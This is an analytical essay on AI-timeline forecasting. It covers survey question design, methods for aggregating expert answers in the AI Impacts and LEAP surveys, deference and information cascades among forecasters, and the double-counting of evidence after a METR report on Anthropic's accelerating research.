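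- How likely is slow, moderate or rapid progress?
- How likely is each scenario to be the panel's most common choice?
- If progress is rapid in your own judgement, what share of the panel will agree? (The organiser repeats this for the other two scenarios.)

The first question shows what people believe about AI but can't be scored. It could still be used, since LEAP already includes unscored questions and offers $200 prizes for the best explanations. The second can be scored from the vote. titotal says the third can be scored too, but the score would depend on the respondent's own judgement of what happened. The institute would therefore have to ask the same person again in 2030, which a standing panel makes possible.

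### When the slowest option is fast

Bouchard's original complaint was about the "slow progress" scenario. In that scenario, by the end of 2030, AI can do about half of freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and can produce a song as good as a major label's. Robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, with occasional help. Panellists had no slower option. Calling this scenario "slow" could suggest to them that less progress would be surprising, and so push their answers towards faster progress.

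The complaint is strongest on robots. When Bouchard wrote, the Metaculus crowd expected a reliable household robot in mid-2032, after the scenario's deadline, though Metaculus defined the robot in more detail. A Morgan Stanley analyst known for optimism about robotics expected a robot for general chores around 2035. Bouchard put the chance of reaching the whole "slow" scenario by the end of 2030 at well under one in 1,000. The complaint has since become much less convincing on software. METR's time horizon is now up to 27 hours, so eight-hour jobs no longer look ambitious, even allowing for METR's tidier tasks.

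One of the LEAP report's authors replied that panellists only had to choose the closest match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse. Some people had told the institute that AI had already reached the "slow" scenario. The first version of the report described that scenario as a plateau close to current abilities, whereas Bouchard called it "either nearly AGI or AGI outright". People who disagree that much about present systems may choose different scenarios even if they expect the same progress.

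Each scenario also combines software, art, driving and housework. If AI writes nearly all software in 2030 but still can't load a dishwasher, panellists will have to decide how much each part counts. Their only guidance is to choose the best match overall.

An experiment could test whether the "slow" label changed the answers. The institute could give a random half of the panel a fourth scenario, with almost no progress since 2025. If the predicted vote for "rapid" were noticeably lower in that half than in the other, the original range of options had influenced people. If only the predicted vote for "slow" were lower, the original wording did little harm. The institute said it was testing the effects of framing within LEAP.

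### A draft question

The draft below uses LEAP's 2026 definition of AGI, shortened here, and asks separately about AI and about the panel.

> AGI means an AI system on sale that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times their cost. (1) What is the percentage chance that AGI will exist by the end of each of these years: 2028, 2030, 2035, 2050 and 2100? Whatever remains after 2100 is your chance that it comes later or never. (2) In January 2036 we will ask this panel whether AGI existed by the end of 2035. How likely is it that more than half will say yes? (3) How likely is that majority if AGI does exist by the end of 2035, and how likely if it does not?

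The organiser can score part 2 and use the other parts to interpret it. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 30% chance, and thinks the chance that a majority says yes is 90% if AGI exists by then and 10% if it doesn't. Their answer to part 2 should be 34% (0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 10%). If they wrote 60%, the organiser can show them the calculation and ask which answer they want to change.

The question should pass these checks before anyone relies on the results:

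1. Write the sentence that will report each result, leaving a blank for the number. If it describes a different event from the question, rewrite one of them. This would have caught the LEAP error.
2. Have a dozen people like those on the panel answer while thinking aloud, as AI Impacts does, and then explain what their percentages refer to. Some may imagine firms adopting AI when the question is only about what exists. Grace and colleagues suspect that this happened in their own survey.
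3. Give a random half of the panel a fixed-probabilities version of part 1, with "never" as a possible answer. Publish both medians as well as the combined one.
4. Give some people a different list of dates that still includes 2035. If their answers for 2035 differ from the rest of the panel's, the list is affecting them.
5. Show anyone who answers below 5% the same figure as odds. A person who wrote 1% should see "1 in 100" and have a chance to change it.
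6. Look for signs of confusion, such as probabilities that fall as the dates get later, or unusually many answers of 0% and 100%. Such a pile-up made Grace and colleagues suspect that respondents had misunderstood a question about the causes of AI progress.
7. Repeat the event and the date beside every answer box, so that nobody has to remember them from an earlier page.

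## Turning many answers into one date

The best-known result of the 2023 AI Impacts survey is a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. The analysts had to make several choices to combine 1,714 people's answers into one curve, which crosses 50% in that year. A reanalysis with different choices, which also included the answers about full automation of labour (FAOL), gave 2073.

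### From three answers to a curve

About half the respondents gave years and the rest gave probabilities, so Grace and colleagues couldn't average the answers directly. For example, someone who gives HLMI a 30% chance by 2043 and a 60% chance by 2063 hasn't named a year for 50%. The researchers therefore turned each person's three answers into a curve with a probability for every year.

The analysts first cleaned up the answers. For example, some people had written a calendar year such as 2033 where the form asked for a number of years, so the analysts subtracted 2023. Then they fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. This is a lopsided curve that starts at zero, which here means the year of the survey. Two numbers determine each curve, so it can pass exactly through two of a respondent's three points but usually only near the third.

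This works well for typical answers. Among people who answered in years, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance of HLMI, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. A gamma curve that matches the 10% and 50% answers reaches 90% after about 53 years.

Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the survey for AI Impacts in 2024, estimates that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. In one case, a respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which cut the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000. The original method minimised the squared difference between probabilities, so this error counted no more than recording 60% for someone who had said 50%.

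These errors hardly affect the combined forecast. Adamczewski got nearly the same result with a better measure of fit, other standard families of curves, and curves of his own design that pass through all three points. The raw answers also give a similar result. People who wrote probabilities gave HLMI an average chance of 35% within 20 years and 55% within 40. A straight line between those averages crosses 50% after 35 years, compared with 34 for the fitted curves.

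The choice of curve could matter more for FAOL, because respondents who gave probabilities put its chance at only 25% on average within 50 years, the longest period on their form. Even Adamczewski's rerun of the original method gave 2110 for FAOL instead of the published 2116.

### Averages and medians

Grace and colleagues combined the curves by averaging their probabilities for each year. They could have used medians instead. An example with two invented experts, Anna and Ben, shows how much this choice can matter.

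| AGI by the end of | Anna | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 2% | 26% |
| 2035 | 80% | 4% | 42% |
| 2040 | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 2050 | 95% | 22% | 58.5% |
| 2070 | 99% | 50% | 74.5% |

Anna's median is 2030 and Ben's is 2070, so the median of their medians is the midpoint, 2050. But the average of their curves reaches 50% in 2040. Anna puts the chance that AGI has arrived by then at 90%, and Ben puts it at 10%. The two methods give different dates because only averaging the curves takes account of how sure each person is.

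The average curve is what someone would believe if they completely trusted an expert picked at random but didn't know which one had been picked. Anna gives AGI by 2040 a 90% chance and Ben gives it 10%, so the average, 50%, matches neither expert's view.

Medians are less sensitive to extreme answers once there are more than two people. Suppose a third expert, Cara, gives AGI a 35% chance by 2040, 50% by 2045 and 60% by 2050. The median of the three medians is now 2045, and the average curve crosses 50% in about 2043. If Ben then decides that AGI will never arrive, the median stays at 2045 but the average curve doesn't cross 50% until about 2048.

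An analyst can also find the median probability for each year, instead of the median year for each probability. Adamczewski believes both methods give the same answer but says he has no proof. They agree for an odd number of people whose curves rise steadily. By 2045 Anna is above 50%, Cara is at 50% and Ben is below it, so the median probability is 50% and both methods give 2045. With only Anna and Ben, the methods disagree, because the median of two probabilities is their average, which gives 2040 instead of 2050. In a survey of hundreds of people, the difference is usually negligible.

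Averaging the years themselves gives absurd results. For a 90% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 50 years and the mean was 457,000. Because "never" was counted as 100 million years, one such answer in 200 raises the mean by half a million years.

Some forecasters prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds because it responds more to very low and very high probabilities than the ordinary average does. If two people say 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5%, and it falls only to about 5% if the lower answer drops to 0.1%. The geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, falls from about 3% to 1%. This sensitivity is an advantage only if the person who wrote 0.1% meant something different from 1%.

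The odds method also fails when people answer 0% or 100%, as many did, because a single such answer can determine the result. Adamczewski found that the ordinary average gives roughly the same result as the odds method with every probability below 10% raised to 10% and every one above 90% lowered to 90%. He thinks this discards a lot of information, especially since half the respondents were asked about 10% and 90%.

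### Where 2073 comes from

Adamczewski's preferred forecast uses medians and combines the answers about tasks (HLMI) and occupations (FAOL), with equal weight for each.

| Forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average of curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, average of curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Most of the shift from 2047 to 2073 comes from adding the FAOL answers. His method and the original one give similar 50% dates for each milestone taken separately. In the raw answers, using the median with no other change moves the 50% point for HLMI from 17 to 20 years ahead among people who wrote years, and from 34 to 40 among people who wrote probabilities.

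Using the median instead of averaging the curves makes a bigger difference at the extremes. The combined forecast reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either of the separate forecasts, although it uses the same answers. A minority of sceptics can keep an average below 80% for centuries, but the median reaches 80% as soon as half the respondents do, however doubtful the others are. At the early end, the median gives less weight to the minority who expect automation soon. The gap between the 20% and 80% dates is therefore 55 years in the combined forecast, compared with 79 for HLMI and 792 for FAOL. This narrower range comes largely from the method and doesn't mean that researchers are surer of the date.

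Adamczewski says he has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement and that he chose it for convenience. He is moderately confident about combining the milestones. He argues that one headline number will spread whatever the analysts do, and that publishing two lets people choose the one they like. Of 20 papers he checked that cite the survey, seven gave at least one of the dates, and six of those gave only the date for HLMI.

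The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, would rather leave out the occupation answers. He argues that the gap between the two dates makes no sense and that researchers probably think more clearly about tasks. The dates are inconsistent, but that doesn't show which one is wrong. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* suggests that most AI researchers have no clear and consistent forecast. If so, 2073 is a compromise between their reactions to two wordings, and 2047 reflects their reaction to just one of them.

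### LEAP's AGI dates

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel gave its spring 2026 forecast in two parts. The experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. Multiplying the second part's probability for each date by 80% gives the overall chance for that date.

| By | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
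|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047, so they reach an overall chance of 40% three years earlier than the experts.

The experts' overall chance reaches 50% when their conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. The conditional chance is 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so a straight line between them reaches 62.5% in the middle of 2057. The true date is probably slightly earlier, because the curve seems to be flattening. It takes 11 years to rise from 25% to 50% and 15 to rise from 50% to 75%.

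A more serious problem is that each of these figures is a median across the panel, and the median answer may come from a different panellist each time. Suppose three panellists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 50%. Assuming it does arrive before 2100, they put the chance that it arrives by 2057 at 60%, 90% and 40% respectively. Multiplying the two medians (80% and 60%) gives a 48% chance of AGI by 2057. Multiplying each panellist's own two answers gives 57%, 72% and 20%, which have a median of 57%.

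Pairing the same numbers differently changes the result again. If the person who said 95% had said 40% for 2057, and the person who said 50% had said 60%, the three overall chances would be 38%, 72% and 30%. The median would then be only 38%, although the published figures would be the same. The institute could remove this uncertainty by multiplying each panellist's own answers before taking the median.

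### Disagreement and uncertainty

A combined forecast of a 50% chance of AGI can come from a panel on which everyone is unsure, or from one on which half the members are certain AGI will arrive and half are certain it won't. If the panel is divided, asking members to explain their reasons might reveal who has the better evidence. Discussion will probably help less if everyone is unsure for the same reasons.

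In the 2023 survey, Adamczewski found that one large group of respondents gave FAOL almost no chance for the years 2080 and 2100, while another considered it nearly certain, so an average of their answers represents almost nobody's view. Opinion on HLMI also varied widely but did not split into two camps.

Forecasters who disagree only slightly can still be very unsure. In Eli Lifland's August 2026 forecast for the Automated Coder, for example, the 10% and 90% dates were 43 years apart, and nearly all of that range came after his median. His median was only 26 months later than Daniel Kokotajlo's, a gap about one-twentieth as long as the range.

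AI researchers disagree with one another about when HLMI will arrive, and they are also individually uncertain. Among those who gave years for HLMI, the median answers for a 10% and a 90% chance were 45 years apart, a rough measure of one person's uncertainty. The middle 70% of their 50% dates ranged from 7 to 50 years ahead, a span of 43 years. The two spans aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that disagreement and individual uncertainty are about equally large. Murphy and colleagues found a similarly even split between the two across LEAP's forecasts.

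Researchers may not realise how much they disagree. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much their view of when HLMI will arrive differed from the typical AI researcher's. Only 10% said "a lot", and 44% said "not much".

Charts of survey results can also hide the disagreement. The published curve for HLMI has a narrow shaded band, which shows how precisely the survey measured the average opinion. Quadrupling the number of respondents would halve the band's width even if they disagreed as much as before. The band narrowed between 2022 and 2023, but Grace and colleagues warn that this reflects the larger sample and not any convergence of views.

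A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart, so Adamczewski shades only the middle half. In his combined forecast, the middle half of respondents put the chance of automation between 1% and 60% by 2048, and between 25% and 100% by 2103. Part of that spread arises because respondents answered differently worded questions.

### Reporting the result

Adamczewski wants people to stop quoting a single 50% year. If there is room for only one sentence, he suggests giving two points on the curve, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This conveys the uncertainty but not the disagreement, so a fuller report should also give the range of individual answers. For HLMI, it could read like this:

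In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 15% responded. Of these, 1,714 estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, assuming no major disruption to science. Averaging the curves fitted to their answers gives a 20% chance by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. The 50% date is 2040 for those who answered with years and 2057 for those who answered with probabilities. Among those who answered with years, the middle 70% put their own 50% date between 2030 and 2073. Another 774 researchers were asked about occupations instead of tasks, and their 50% date was 2116.

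That is about a hundred words longer than "experts expect AGI by 2047", but it shows that the date depends heavily on the question and that the experts disagree. A report on a two-part forecast such as LEAP's should also give the chance that the event happens at all and the overall chance that it happens by each date.

The organisers should publish the individual answers with names removed, the code, and their rules for handling "never" and inconsistent replies. Katja Grace suggests in the AI Impacts *FAQ* that misunderstandings may have spread partly because the organisers described their methods too briefly. Small details can change the result. For example, the 2022 survey's 50% date for HLMI moved from 2059 to 2060 after AI Impacts revised its code and data cleaning.

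Anyone comparing two rounds of a survey should process both the same way. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the results of the 2024 round as "sooner than we thought". AI Impacts had planned to use Adamczewski's code for later rounds. If analysts combined the HLMI and FAOL answers in a new round and compared the result with 2047, they could report a delay of about 25 years even if every researcher gave the same answers as before.

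## Testing whether agreement is evidence or shared belief

Within two weeks of one another in November 2026, several well-known forecasters moved their dates for advanced AI earlier. Nearly all of them gave the same reason, a report by the evaluator METR on how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Their agreement would be strong evidence if each had found separate grounds to move, but if they all relied on this report, it is only about as strong as the evidence in the report.

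### The charge

A year earlier, in the MIT Technology Review essay *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (2025), the journalist Will Douglas Heaven had argued that belief in AGI works much like a conspiracy theory. He concedes that the comparison is inexact and says he doesn't want to dismiss the field's real results. His argument has four main premises, and each has a reply.

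He first argues that the goal is so vague that the claim that AGI is near can't be refuted. Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" for a 2007 book, said that he'd had no especially clear definition in mind and hadn't felt he needed one. The AI Now Institute, which studies the tech industry's power, adds that the time scales are as unclear as the definition. This criticism is fair for slogans such as "AGI 2027", but much weaker against a forecast with a stated threshold, such as the AI Futures Project's date for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

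Heaven also objects that "deadlines come and go with a shrug". When GPT-5 disappointed people in summer 2025, believers moved their dates later and did not ask whether AGI was attainable at all. He quotes Jeremy Cohen, a scholar who studied an Arizona group whose members thought they were immortal. When some died, the others decided that the dead must have brought it on themselves. But moving a date somewhat later is the right response to somewhat disappointing news, whereas the Arizona group did not revise its belief at all. To support the charge, a critic has to show that forecasters revise too little, or only ever in one direction.

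The third premise is that believers profit. An AI executive told the magazine that AGI always has to be six months to a year away, because a later date would make it hard to recruit people from Jane Street, a trading firm. This motive is a good reason to give a company's claims less weight, though it doesn't make them false. The premise also fits some forecasters badly. David Krueger, an AI researcher who expects AGI in about five years, told Heaven that development should stop immediately. AI Now answers that such warnings also help the industry by making its products sound powerful. That may be true, but it would explain Krueger's date only if he gained from the industry's success. Forecasters are more likely to be biased by the readers, donations and influence that early dates bring them.

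Finally, Heaven describes a division between insiders and outsiders. He writes that researchers who take AGI for granted seem to know something he doesn't, but none of them has been able to tell him what it is. Krueger replied that the real article of faith is believing AGI won't come. Neither remark helps an outsider decide who is right. Insiders do sometimes have private evidence, and the way to check is to have someone independent examine it, as METR tried to do at Anthropic.

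An essay published by Just Tech, a social-science programme, goes further than Heaven, arguing that predictions of an AI apocalypse repeat ancient religious prophecies and so matter little for policy. This doesn't follow, because a warning can resemble an ancient story and still need checking, as flood warnings do. Lindsay (2025) is more careful in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, where he says that the excitement and shifting definitions around AGI make him suspicious.

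In a 2006 survey of sociological research on many technologies, Mads Borup and three colleagues described such expectations as tools that attract money, recruit people and coordinate their work. A promise that enough people accept can therefore help to make itself true, as when chip companies planned their investments around Moore's law. It can also fail, and AI Now gives the example of the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the US government spent a billion dollars in the 1980s, partly out of fear of Japan, without getting the AI it had hoped for. Showing that a belief spread socially therefore doesn't settle whether it is correct.

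### Deference and cascades

A person's independent impression is what they believe from the evidence before giving weight to other people's beliefs. People who have studied AI very little will usually forecast better if they defer to someone who has studied it a lot. But if they publish that person's date as their own, readers can mistake it for a second independent forecast.

In October 2022, Sam Clarke and a co-author asked users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites popular with people in AI safety, whose views on timelines they relied on most. Their *Deference on AI timelines* (2023) reports 91 responses. Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else, followed by Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky. Anyone could respond, and the survey didn't ask how much people deferred,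 so it can't show what share of the field's opinion comes from deference. It does suggest that a few people have a lot of influence. Three of them (Cotra, Kokotajlo and Christiano) were among those who warned in November 2026 of very fast progress.

Economists call the extreme case an information cascade. Imagine people guessing in turn whether AGI will come early or late. Each has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time, and each hears the earlier guesses but not the reasons for them. If the first two people say "early", a third whose own evidence points to "late" has two hints for "early" and one for "late", and so says "early" too. Everyone after that is in the same position, so no one can infer their private evidence from their guesses.

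If people in this group follow their own hint when the evidence is evenly balanced, the group settles on the wrong answer about 16% of the time, however many people join. If a hundred people instead wrote down their guesses before hearing anyone else's, the majority would almost never be wrong.

AGI forecasters are better placed than the people in this example, because they usually publish their reasons and new data keep arriving. One strong public result can break a cascade. The risk is greatest when people can see a respected forecaster's conclusion but not the evidence behind it.

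### How many experts a panel is worth

Cascades are one reason experts make the same mistakes. Another is that they learned from the same people. A Lawfare review of a book by Adam Becker traces much of today's thinking about AI to a loosely shared vision created by Yudkowsky, the novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Heaven reports that many engineers at the leading companies grew up reading Yudkowsky.

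A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose *n* experts are equally reliable and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *r*. If each expert's error has variance *v*, the error of their average has variance *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* fully independent experts would have variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the panel is worth:

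*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 50 experts and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent experts is 50/25.5, or about two. The table assumes each expert's date is typically off by ten years.

| Correlation of errors | 50 experts count as | 1,000 experts count as | Typical error of the 50 experts' average | Typical spread among the 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1,000 | 1.4 years | 10 years |
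| 0.1 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 3.4 years | 9.5 years |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 7.1 years | 7.1 years |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 9.5 years | 3.2 years |

The last two columns show why agreement can mislead. As the correlation rises, the experts' dates move closer together, but their average becomes less accurate. A panel whose members all say 2030, give or take three years, could easily be off by ten years.

Adding more people from the same circle hardly helps, because the effective number of independent experts can never exceed 1/*r*. At a correlation of 0.5, a panel that gains another 50 similar experts is still equivalent to only about two independent ones. Adding 50 experts from a different circle, whose errors were unrelated to those of the first, would raise that number to about four.

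The formula is only a rough guide, because experts aren't all equally correlated and nobody can measure *r* for AGI itself, which will arrive at most once. An organiser can estimate *r* from the same people's errors on questions that have already been settled. The estimate has to use the correlation of their errors, not their answers, because good forecasters will agree whenever they are right, which is often.

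### What METR reported from inside Anthropic

From August to October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its researchers. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also said it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team wasn't unanimous.

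The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the benchmark-based Epoch Capabilities Index. The score rose 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers.

METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. It ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but thought causes other than AI played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

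Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR states that it "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. METR couldn't publish its grounds for attributing most of the speed-up to AI.

Forecasters reacted quickly to the report. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project called it the biggest reason for their new forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, had previously given even odds of one arriving before 2029. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who built the Full Takeoff Model, described a "strong update" towards shorter timelines. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists Christiano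 and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel among others who gave new and alarming forecasts. Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explained why a doubling would matter so much. AI improves through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. For algorithms alone to double the overall pace, they must improve roughly two to three times as fast. Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra then allowed for good ideas becoming harder to find and estimated that labour would have to increase about tenfold.

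She noted that this fits what Anthropic's staff say, that the best internal model makes them about 12 times faster. The match is less impressive than it sounds because her range is wide enough to fit many possible answers, and the figure of 12 comes from informal emoji polls of employees, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

### One source counted many times

Cotra works at METR, but she took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted report. She thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her post, and Ryan Greenblatt for help with the modelling. None of this is improper, and it probably improved the post. But although Cotra, Davidson and the AI Futures Project all changed their forecasts in the same fortnight, they did not carry out three separate investigations of Anthropic.

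Double counting can change a forecast a lot. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 25% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, or odds of 1 to 3. She thinks METR's findings are twice as likely if one is coming that soon as if it isn't, so her odds should rise to 2 to 3, or 40%. If she then treats the reactions of four commentators as four more findings of the same strength, her odds become 32 to 3, or 91%. The commentators can still help her understand what METR's result implies, because each of them thought that through, but they can't tell her whether the result is right.

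The same problem affects the AI Futures Project's new forecast, which compares six methods.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's result | February 2027 | METR's estimate |
| Extending AI's recent gains in research skill | July or September 2027 | The recent pace of progress |
| Extending the gain in research speed per benchmark point | July or December 2027 | Benchmark scores, and staff reports for the later date |
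| Extending the level of automation at Anthropic | Late 2027 | Anthropic's own chart |
| Davidson's simple model | Some time in 2027 | An assumption that AI can keep accelerating its own research |
| Extending staff's reported speed-up | Mid-2028 | Staff reports |

Most of the six methods rely on figures from METR or Anthropic. If their errors had a correlation of 0.7, which is only a guess, the six together would provide about as much evidence as 1.3 independent methods.

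Less of this was new than the reaction suggests, at least among the published numbers. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and called a higher figure plausible. In July, Kwa (2026) argued that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, based on Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day. Others at METR disagreed with him. An earlier analysis, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, had inferred a big jump from Anthropic's published results for one model, Claude Mythos Preview.

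In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz made only a minor change to his forecast after METR's report, and he thinks that people who made large changes were correcting an earlier mistake. In the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before the report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. An earlier benchmark estimate was about 1.7, and METR's data on unreleased models raised it to 1.9.

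The main news was that outsiders had examined the private evidence and broadly believed it. The report should therefore change people's views roughly in proportion to how much they trust METR. There are good reasons to trust it. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for failing to support its conclusion. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's staff also hadn't expected much acceleration, so they were not simply confirming what they already believed.

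There are also reasons for caution, most of which METR disclosed. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

Davidson's post shows how easily a writer can omit such a condition. In the 12 November version, he says without qualification that AI is already much better at AI research than he had realised. In the 18 November version, he makes the claim conditional on taking the METR report "at face value".

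### Other explanations for the speed-up

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist challenges METR's explanation most directly, in a comment on the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn by trial and reward to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited AI agents with that speed-up, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same one-off benefit from the same kind of training, only later.

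This would explain why METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other developers. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. METR thinks causes other than AI mattered in late 2025, which is compatible with nostalgebraist's account of how the acceleration began. METR and nostalgebraist disagree about why it has continued, and METR's evidence on that is redacted.

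*dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, also questions the curve by redrawing METR's chart in several ways. The data also fitted a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. That is still a substantial acceleration, but it leaves less for AI-driven research to explain. Checks like this can't go much deeper without the hidden data. By contrast, ErnestScribbler, who reanalysed METR's time horizons, could test several versions of the calculation and ask METR for the specific data still missing.

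Karthik Tadepalli had second thoughts after writing an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that Anthropic may be going faster because it has more computing power for experiments, which is separate from the training runs that METR ruled out as a cause. He also objects to the step from automated AI research to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. People with long timelines mostly doubt that step because they think AI will lack data from fields outside AI research, and METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds.

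Davidson takes a position in between. He argues that if more labour has doubled the pace, a shortage of computing power for experiments can't be as tight a limit as some economists have claimed, though it could still become a tight limit later.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists known for criticising AI hype, dispute the importance of the date. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new methods slowly and often have to learn by using them. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they add that no threshold of ability will bring sudden effects, so an announcement of AGI would give businesses and governments little guidance on what to do. METR's finding doesn't refute this, since it concerns progress inside one company. Their argument gives no reason to doubt that AI will soon automate AI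 research, only to doubt that everything will change when it does.

### Evidence named in advance

People can interpret almost any result as support for what they already think, so a result is stronger evidence if they said beforehand what would change their minds. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* did this months before METR's report, stating in the rest of its title that such a gain would radically shorten the author's timelines. Anthropic's staff survey alone wasn't convincing, so the post also asked how the company had worded it and how long people had spent answering.

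Anthropic had also set a test in its July 2026 safety policy, which defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as a pace twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, where AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks METR's findings meet this definition. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

nostalgebraist's explanation can supply a similar test for doubters, though Heaven's essay doesn't set one. After OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, its scores rose in a roughly straight line at the faster rate. If Anthropic has had the same one-off benefit, its scores should do the same. If AI is speeding up the work that produces better AI, Anthropic's line should keep getting steeper, unless something else holds it back. Another year of scores should make it much clearer which is happening.

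### Revision in both directions

Forecasters who follow the evidence should sometimes move their dates later. Greenblatt's check in August 2025, for example, counted against the fastest case he had considered. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later during 2025 and then, in 2026, moved them earlier. This looks much more like ordinary updating than the shrug Heaven describes.

The direction of a good forecaster's next revision should also be hard to guess, because anyone who expects to have an earlier date next month should adopt it now. The AI Futures Project moved to earlier dates in April, August and November 2026. Three revisions would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance, so this is weak evidence of a problem. The problem, if there is one, is that the group reacts too slowly to news, as Mowshowitz alleges. Slow reactions are compatible with shared belief,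 because people reluctant to leave their friends' consensus will also move in small steps.

### Dates that recede

According to an old joke, AI is always 20 years away. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for this pattern in 95 dated predictions. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they were made. The researchers found no evidence for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death.

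Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts', which became their paper's most quoted finding. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts showed that the finding came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. AI Impacts later analyzed the predictions and found that people working specifically on AGI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did, which is consistent with optimists choosing that work.

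The clustering of forecasts around 20 years is still a reason for suspicion. Twenty years is close enough to interest people and far enough away that the forecaster is unlikely to face the consequences of being wrong. For example, I. J. Good's central date was 20 years away in 1959 and 24 years away in 1970.

The AI Impacts surveys of conference authors allow a better test because they repeated the same questions. If forecasters merely push their dates back as time passes, the number of years left should stay about the same from one survey to the next.

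| Survey | HLMI, 50% date | Years away | FAOL, 50% date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |

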